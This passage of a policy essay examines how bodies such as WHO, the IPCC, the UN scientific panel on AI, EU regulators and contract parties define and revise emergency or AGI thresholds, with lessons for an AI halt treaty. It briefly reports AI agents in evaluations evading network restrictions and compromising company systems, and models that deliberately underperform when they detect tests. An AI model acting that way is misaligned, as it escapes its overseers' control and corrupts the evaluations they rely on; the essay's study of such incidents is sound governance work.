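The procedure can be quick. The first committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared the H1N1 emergency the same day, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records.

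Chan was much slower over Ebola in West Africa. WHO knew about the outbreak in March 2014, but she did not declare an emergency until August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained emails from June in which WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency and worried that it would anger African governments and hurt their economies.

They had some reason to worry about the economies. An independent panel reported in 2015 that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. David Heymann of the think tank Chatham House recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that, under the 1969 version of the Regulations, some countries had failed to report outbreaks because they feared such measures.

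*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is an account by one of the committee's 15 members. At its first meeting, on 22 and 23 January 2020, the committee split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration, partly because the only options were a full emergency or none. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. By the second meeting, on 30 January, there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries. Almost all the members now supported a declaration, and Tedros made it that day.

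Many governments did little in response. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that most countries had waited through February to see what would happen. Some acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no consequences under the Regulations at the time.

In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee had advised against it. He disclosed how the members had split, which made clear that the decision was his. When a new variant spread in 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared a continental emergency a day before WHO acted. *From PHEIC to PHECs* calls this newer power to declare continental emergencies pivotal for Africa, and notes that the composition and reasoning of WHO's committees have often drawn criticism. When a second body can also declare an emergency, it is harder for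 the first to delay without explanation.

Tedros went further in May 2026, when he declared an Ebola emergency before convening a committee. No director-general had done that before, according to WHO (2026). Article 12 allowed it because he had consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explained how the outbreak met each part of the definition. It was extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a far larger outbreak than anyone had detected, and because this species of the virus had no approved vaccine. It had already crossed a border, with two cases reported in Uganda on 15 and 16 May. It also needed a coordinated response. Two days after the declaration, the committee's advice "aligned" with his decision, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*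 (2026).

That declaration came after about 80 suspected deaths, compared with nearly 1,700 deaths before the 2019 declaration. Uganda had no new cases from 16 July to late August, when WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) appeared. But WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, and names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The virus had also been spreading for some time before anyone noticed it. An AI body that could decide within two days would likewise act late if a company kept its strongest system secret.

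### Reasons that are not in the definition

The best-known case of a committee straying from the Regulations is the three refusals over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019. In April 2019 the committee said that there was "no added benefit" to declaring an emergency, though benefit is not a criterion in the Regulations' definition of one. In 13 earlier refusals, committees had said that the conditions were not met or that the event was not an emergency.

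By the June meeting, about 1,400 people had died and the virus had reached Uganda. The committee again advised against a declaration because it considered the overall risk of international spread low and feared damage to the Congolese economy. It changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. Although the wording of the definition stayed the same, the earlier refusals come close to moving the goalposts, because the committee was weighing what a declaration would do to one country as well as whether the outbreak fitted the definition.

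To find out how common such reasoning was, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks for *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*. They recorded which of the three criteria each statement relied on and how it explained the decision. Committees often failed to say which criteria an event had met, and they applied the criteria inconsistently. Members may have given fuller reasons in their closed meetings, but other governments saw only the statements.

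*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compared the international responses to H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. Responses were quicker when US citizens had caught the disease and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays, but not when the disease was more severe or threatened more people. Three outbreaks are too few to establish a pattern, and Hoffman and Silverberg offered these findings only as hypotheses to test. Still, an AI body that depended on one country for funding might also respond faster to some countries' concerns than to others'.

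WHO has also treated a plain time limit loosely. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after a declaration, but WHO kept renewing its recommendations for the 2014 polio emergency for more than a decade.

### The 2009 dispute over "pandemic"

The most damaging dispute over a wording change concerned a WHO web page that had for several years described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, nine days after Chan declared the H1N1 emergency, a CNN reporter asked WHO about this description, since the new flu seemed fairly mild. WHO removed the phrase, and a spokeswoman said that the old wording had been a mistake and that the definition of a pandemic had nothing to do with severity.

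WHO used a separate six-phase scale to decide when a pandemic had begun. It had published a revised version in April, but had started the revision well before anyone found the new virus. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. Neither this version nor the previous one, from 2005, required severe illness. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan announced phase 6 and described the pandemic as moderate.

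The announcement was worth a lot of money to vaccine makers. Some governments had signed contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, and several ended up with far more vaccine than they used. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who led the health subcommittee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, called H1N1 a false pandemic. He alleged that WHO had relaxed its definition of a pandemic under the influence of drug companies, and that the virus would not have qualified under the old one.

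Suspicion grew in June 2010, when the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published these conflicts of interest. It also withheld the names of all Emergency Committee members except the chair until the pandemic was over.

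A committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, conducted the official review. In May 2011 it reported finding no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on the decision to declare a pandemic. But it agreed with critics that WHO had described pandemics inconsistently, made the phases needlessly complicated and lacked a consistent way to measure severity. It also agreed that keeping the names of the emergency committee's members secret had increased suspicion. WHO now publishes those names. Although the report was quite critical, the review was not fully independent, because the director-general appoints such committees under the Regulations.

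Peter Doshi argued in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza and had only various descriptions and the phases. If so, Wodarg was wrong that WHO had removed severity from its formal test, because severity had never been part of it. But governments had planned for a catastrophe, and the test they relied on measured only how widely a virus had spread. H1N1 could therefore meet this test without being what most people meant by a pandemic, much as GPT-6 Astra solved ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly without convincing its makers that it was AGI.

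WHO would probably have avoided much of the dispute if it had corrected the web page a year earlier. An AI body that reworded its public description of general AI in the week a leading system passed the test would face the same accusation, even if the annex did not change. The body would need to state in advance which text decides whether a system counts as general AI.

### The 2024 amendments

Governments have since written a definition of the worst kind of outbreak into the Regulations. The United States and forty other countries first proposed revisions after COVID-19, and the Health Assembly adopted a much reduced set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments were the most significant changes to global health rules in two decades, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024).

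They make a "pandemic emergency" the highest level of alert. It must meet the existing definition of an international emergency and be caused by a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely in several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. Severity now counts, but "high risk" still leaves the director-general a good deal of discretion. Member states turned down a proposal for a lower "early action alert", so the committee's first decision is still yes or no, a restriction that troubled some of its members in January 2020.

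Parties can opt out of amendments to the Regulations, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains. The new amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025, but eleven had rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed their parliaments' approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty.

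The Biden administration started the process and endorsed the result, but about a year later, in July 2025, the Trump administration rejected it (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). The United States left WHO in January 2026. A halt treaty could lose its most important member in the same way after an election.

The new tier has not yet caused a conflict. Tedros considered it in May 2026 and decided that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify. If he declares a pandemic emergency, some countries may not recognise the category. That disagreement may not matter much while WHO only gives advice, but it would matter in a halt treaty.

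The amendments also took more than three and a half years to enter into force after the first American proposal, while the May 2026 finding came two days after the first case in Uganda. The slow amendment procedure has done little harm so far because the general definition from 2005 still fits new diseases, but an annex of AI benchmarks would go out of date sooner.

### Giving one official the power to halt

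A halt treaty could copy several parts of this procedure. The host government would have a fixed time to respond and argue its case, but could not postpone the decision. A named official would then make the finding and take responsibility for it, as Tedros did over mpox. Some draft halt treaties would also give emergency powers to a technical director. The official should be required to publish reasons under each part of the definition, as in the 2026 Ebola statement. Committee members should be able to publish a dissent. Article 52 gives that right to members of the panel that reviews the Regulations, but the article on Emergency Committees requires only a brief summary of their meetings.

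The speed would be harder to copy. In 2026 the affected governments cooperated, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness. A country with the leading AI laboratory would be much less likely to agree that its system had met the test. Tedros could also act on limited evidence because his recommendations were not binding and he could withdraw them if he was wrong. An official whose finding would compel a halt would want much stronger evidence.

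An AI official would also face more pressure than WHO's director-general. WHO's member states elect the director-general and pay for the organisation. In 2014 officials hesitated to offend some of the world's poorest governments, even though a declaration would bring only advice. An AI official might have to stop the most valuable project in a country that paid a large share of the treaty body's budget. Limiting the official to one long term and preventing governments from withholding contributions would each help a little, but neither would stop a powerful state from leaving.

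Separating the finding from its consequences would also help. In 2019 the same committee judged whether there was an emergency and worried about what a declaration would do to the Congolese economy. The AI official could decide only whether a system met the definition, while the parties decided separately on compensation or on how long the halt should last. Companies and governments would still lobby the official, who would know what a finding would lead to. But economic harm would no longer be a valid reason to withhold a finding, and other governments could object if it appeared in the published reasons.

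## IPCC consensus and the UN scientific panel on AI

WHO's director-general can declare an emergency against the advice of most of the committee, as Tedros did over mpox. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a finding normally reaches the main summary only when none of the 195 member governments still objects to it. The IPCC cannot bind anyone, and its reports, unlike those of the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, do not lead to votes on binding limits. But people often treat it as the model for an expert body on AI, and its members have negotiated the wording of scientific findings for more than 30 years.

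### How governments approve a finding

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports, assessing published research instead of doing new experiments. Other experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment on the draft summary. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally gave experts eight weeks to comment. Under the IPCC (2024) rules, review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain among scientists.

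Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the underlying chapters as a comprehensive and balanced view of the subject, without line-by-line approval (IPCC factsheet, 2024). After that, authors can make only minor corrections and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary.

Authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, so a government cannot easily add a false statement. But it can refuse to accept a true one, and delegates often respond by softening or dropping the sentence. A finding dropped from a climate summary is still in the chapters, but if a halt treaty used the same procedure, dropping the sentence "this system matches skilled adults across most cognitive tasks" would prevent the halt from starting.

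If each of 195 governments independently had a 1% chance of refusing to accept that sentence, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. The government of the country with the leading laboratory would have a far higher than 1% chance of refusing.

### What the summaries leave out

The best-known cuts came at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary of the IPCC's report on limiting emissions had graphs of emissions by country income group, which showed rapid growth in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Negotiations on what became the Paris Agreement were due to finish the next year, and some governments feared that the income groups would influence which countries had to reduce emissions. Governments removed the graphs from the summary, but they stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the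 chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

Three articles in the journal *Science* that July disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor and two co-authors thought the summary had lost information that policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash and two others argued that sorting countries by income had political implications from the start, and that authors should make such choices more carefully. Ottmar Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who had helped lead the report, compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators, and defended cooperation between them. Dubash's point would also apply to an AI annex, because how tests are grouped into "cognitive abilities" can determine which company's system looks general.

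Cuts on this scale are unusual. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries and found that government review generally lengthened the text, by 17% or more, but that politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. Several of the researchers had helped run an IPCC working group, so they were not outsiders. But their result fits the events in Berlin, and a finding that starts a halt would also be extremely sensitive politically.

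EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* said that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of the 2023 summary, while IISD, a research institute whose reporters attend the meetings, noted that no single delegation dominated. The session ended 49 hours late, which led to complaints about inclusivity. Small delegations can find it hard to stay that long, so a consensus may depend partly on which delegations are still present at the end.

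The IPCC has also faced criticism for overstating a danger. Its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim appeared in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had checked line by line. After the error became public, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the reviewers judged the process successful overall but recommended a stronger role for review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest and written comments from governments before the approval meeting. The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response, including those for approval sessions.

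Removing governments from the process would not remove every bias. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to predictions of Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and suggested that norms such as restraint and scepticism make scientists reluctant to report alarming results. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out a possible acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the IPCC judged that the published research gave no adequate basis for a figure. A few cases cannot establish how common the bias is, and the glacier error overstated the danger.

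This scientific caution could work against a halt. Rogoff's cautious central banker worries most about inflation, so the equivalent AI expert would rather halt too early than too late. The scientists Brysse and colleagues describe worry instead about making a claim that turns out to be wrong, so they might wait for several more studies before agreeing that a machine had matched human beings.

The main argument for government approval is that it makes the findings harder for governments to disown. Mach and colleagues write that it "builds joint ownership" of the findings by scientists and governments. In 2021, oil exporters joined in approving the statement that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming while saying that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later the United States,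 Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the climate talks "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving the IPCC. Approval can make it more embarrassing for a government to reject a finding, but a government that would have to stop its most valuable AI project might reject it anyway.

### Who decides when warming has passed 1.5°C

The 1.5°C limit in climate policy resembles a trigger. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They chose 1.5°C for political as well as scientific reasons, after small island states had campaigned for it. Scientists had to supply the operational test because the governments did not define which years count as pre-industrial or how long the temperature must stay above 1.5°C.

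The IPCC measures warming against 1850–1900 and uses a long-term average, because a single year can be unusually hot for natural reasons such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Its 2018 report used a 30-year average centred on the present and assumed that the recent trend would continue through the second half of that period. Its 2021 report used 20-year averages and dated the crossing of 1.5°C to the middle of the first 20-year period with an average above that level.

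The 2021 definition delays confirmation by about ten years. If the first 20-year period with an average above the limit ran from 2019 to 2038, the world would have crossed the limit around the end of 2028, but measurements could not confirm it until the end of 2038. At the present warming rate of roughly 0.27°C a decade, the average of the past 20 years is about a quarter of a degree below the current level. In 2023, Richard Betts of the UK's weather service and colleagues proposed averaging the past ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. This would remove most of the delay, but people could dispute the forecast.

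The question became urgent with 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, estimated that year's warming at about 1.55°C. Some commentators declared the limit dead, but the WMO replied that one year did not breach the Paris goal and estimated long-term warming at 1.34–1.41°C. Two studies published in early 2025 used climate models to assess what such a hot year implied. One concluded that the world had probably already entered the 20-year period whose average will reach 1.5°C.

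The IPCC had published its definition years before the WMO told people that the temperature threshold had not been reached, just after they had seen measured temperatures pass it. Without that earlier definition, the WMO's answer could have looked like a change to the test after the fact. WHO had no such defence in 2009, when it changed its web page on pandemics during a pandemic.

Scientists have also revised the measurement of warming with little political dispute. In the 2021 report, better data and methods raised the estimate of past warming by about 0.1°C, roughly four years' worth at the present rate. Governments probably objected little because crossing 1.5°C does not oblige them to do anything new. If crossing that threshold automatically closed coal plants, they would have examined the data and methods much more carefully.

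A halt treaty would not need such long averages. Temperatures vary from year to year, but a developer can usually rerun a capable system once it has built one. AI scores vary largely because of the set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The treaty could therefore require repeated runs over a few days and specify whether the average score across set-ups or the score from the best one counts.

### The UN panel on AI

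The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to an IPCC for AI, but governments do not approve its reports. Its mandate, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three years in a personal capacity. At most two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can add thematic briefs. It cannot cover military AI, which would exclude some of the systems that most worry the parties to a halt treaty.

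The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General had drawn up. The United States objected, and Inquirer quoted the US representative as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the UN panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He also points out that four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, so independence from governments does not guarantee independence from industry.

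The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so delegates cannot remove a graph at the last minute, as they did in Berlin. Governments still have some influence over the panel, because the General Assembly appoints its members and can decide in the 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel's mandate.

The mandate does not specify how the panel's 40 members should reach conclusions or handle disagreement. Before the negotiations ended, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a council that could amend a report's wording, with each amendment requiring a two-thirds vote and dissenting opinions noted. The General Assembly did not adopt this proposal. By contrast, the UK government's published rules for the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert assessment, allow authors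 to note dissenting views when differences persist.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claimed a "broad consensus" but said no member was expected to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreements and not published a method for reaching conclusions. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Readers cannot tell whether one member or 15 doubted a particular finding. This would be a serious defect in a body that could start a halt or whose "broad scientific consensus" was required to lift a ban.

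The panel cannot start a halt. Its FAQ says it is "not a regulatory body" and does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It also has not defined general intelligence. The main text of the July report mentions artificial general intelligence only once, in a passage that calls AI "a moving target" and lists the terms people have used for it. The panel describes general-purpose AI as able to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks, but this sets no human-level standard. Many current systems already fit that description, so a treaty that used it as a trigger would require an immediate halt.

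The report is more useful on measurement. The panel wrote that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model. By that standard, it would be legitimate to test the set-up that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning if customers could use it. The panel also warned that models may detect a test and deliberately score low, whether or not a human has told them to. It did not propose a pass mark or choose between benchmarks.

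### Did the panel's definition of AI leave people out?

Two weeks after the report appeared, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI was a political choice. The panel described AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compared this with earlier definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act.

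| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in their levels of it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have varying degrees of it |

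The texts support his description of the wording. The panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives, so someone who read only that paragraph would not learn that companies decide what a system is for. However, the OECD had already dropped "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, partly to cover systems that learn objectives nobody wrote down, and the panel went further in the same direction.

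Salvaggio's larger claim, that the definition undermines much of the report, is weaker. He quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The panel also wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio also attributes the definition to co-chair Yoshua Bengio's concern with existential risk. He may be right, but the panel has not published records of its discussions that would settle the question.

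Whatever the motive, such changes could matter in a halt treaty. If the treaty covered only systems with "human-defined" objectives, a developer could argue that a system that had formed its own goals was exempt, although it might be the most dangerous kind. The panel's broader wording avoids this problem but does not identify who has to stop, so the treaty would need a separate clause that puts the duty to stop on the developer and its government.

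These definitions also changed three times in seven years without anyone amending a treaty. If a halt treaty adopted whatever definition of AI the UN panel currently uses, the panel's 40 experts could change the treaty's scope when they write the introduction to an annual report. Negotiators could prevent this by copying a dated version of the definition into the treaty.

### Two months or six years

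The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published its findings much faster than the IPCC. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September, less than three months after the incident it examines ended. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, and even the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C took almost three years from the governments' request.

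The IPCC assesses thousands of studies, whereas the brief focuses on one incident. Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel published this one as an "advance unedited version" and expects to post updates. A treaty could let a first version trigger a short pause and an inspection, but require a reviewed version before a full halt.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The panel set no threshold for "reliably" and did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control was. A treaty body would need much more than this quick assessment, because it would have to reach a yes-or-no finding about a particular system.

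The panel's brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The panel has no power to demand such information. A company whose system was about to trigger a halt would have good reason to disclose nothing, so a treaty body would need a legal right to inspect the system to work nearly this fast.

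## Revision powers and changing tests in AI laws, contracts and benchmarks

The UN's scientific panel can advise governments about AI but controls no threshold. Some companies, legislators and benchmark designers control one or have drafted a law that would create one. They have often revised their tests, usually for defensible reasons, although many of them also stood to gain from the changes.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

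For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but gave no way to measure this.

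A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profits. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A very popular product with a narrow range of skills might have passed this test. The test was also less objective than it looks, because it depended on how much the systems could earn, which somebody would have had to forecast.

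OpenAI gained from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Yet until October 2025 OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. They also made less depend on the outcome, which presumably made an outside judge easier to accept. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

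In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the technology site The Verge both inferred that the clause no longer applied. Neither company had announced a declaration of AGI for the panel to verify.

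The companies replaced a vague concept with a financial test, then an expert panel, and finally fixed dates. Dates suit a contract about money because nobody can dispute whether a date such as 2030 has arrived. A halt treaty could also start on a date, but it would stop companies whether or not any of them had built a general system.

The two companies could drop the clause because both agreed to. Parties to a halt treaty could do the same. If the two governments with the leading laboratories both decided they would lose too much from a halt, a rule requiring their consent to any change would not stop them from weakening the test together. States outside the treaty would still face the risks.

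### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a concept of generality that is much weaker than human-level ability. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

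Engineers estimate that number for a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall outside the presumption, though it would probably be almost as capable.

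The Act lets officials make exceptions to the threshold in such cases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A panel of independent experts can prompt this by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

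The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, which is a legal measure it adopts under a power given to it by the legislature. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. If neither objects, the change binds everyone. Either institution can also take the power away from the Commission.

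This would take three to six months after adoption, which is fast enough for many AI tests. An ordinary Montreal Protocol adjustment takes 13 to 16 months. Like the Protocol, however, the Act makes it as easy to raise the threshold as to lower it. It requires the Commission to keep the figure in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If developers needed half as much computation each year for the same ability, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, which would justify lowering the threshold. But "state of the art" could also support raising it, on the ground that a model using 10²⁵ operations is no longer exceptional.

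When the Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025, it left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged but put a number on "significant generality". A model would normally count as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and could generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had proposed 10²² a few months earlier and raised the figure tenfold after consulting companies and others. It also kept exceptions, so a large model that only transcribes speech would not count.

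The Commission had a reasonable case for the higher number, because the lower one would have covered many small models. But it made the change in guidelines, which Parliament and the Council have no formal right to block. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but companies will usually follow the regulator's reading. Drafters who restrict changes to an AI annex would therefore also need to restrict "guidance" about its key terms.

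The Act has been a mild test of these powers, because crossing the 10²⁵ threshold leads to extra duties rather than a halt, and under the original timetable the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Even so, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models in late 2023, when French and German start-ups were building them. Governments like these would have votes in the Council if the Commission proposed a threshold that covered their own companies.

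### A proposed American ban: "match" or "exceed"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, would base a ban on a concept of general ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill differed. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", while the press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

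The sponsors released the bill on 23 September. Reports on the released bill all describe a definition that requires a system to outperform people, not just match them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise wrote that the system must exceed human cognitive ability. The bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability.

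Suppose a system is better than people in 45 of 100 domains, equal to them in 20 and worse in 35. It matches or exceeds human performance in 65 domains, which is surely a broad range, so the September summary would ban it. It exceeds human performance in only 45, which is not most, so the definition that Stan describes would allow it unless it could disempower humanity. The two versions could sound the same in a speech, but the choice between them would determine whether the agreement bans AGI or only superintelligence.

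Experts would have little formal control over that choice. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would write rules for AI development, covering matters such as the plans companies submit before they start. A board would give the department scientific and technical advice. Neither the sponsors nor the news reports mention any power for the department or the board to change the definition of superintelligence, so changing it would presumably take another act of Congress.

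The department would still have to decide which systems fit the definition, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges must interpret unclear laws themselves rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. Judges could therefore decide what counts as "most domains or tasks".

The department would also have some control over a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Stan reported that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or shorten it by writing the rules quickly, without changing the computation threshold.

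A rival approach lets an official propose a new threshold but not adopt it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, covering systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the energy secretary could write a different definition by rule, but it would apply only if Congress approved it. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it could leave a bad threshold in place for years, since Congress has struggled to pass AI laws at all. Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass too.

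### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Benchmark designers revise their tests much more freely than legislators do, because nobody else has to agree. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle is different, so a model cannot pass by memorising answers.

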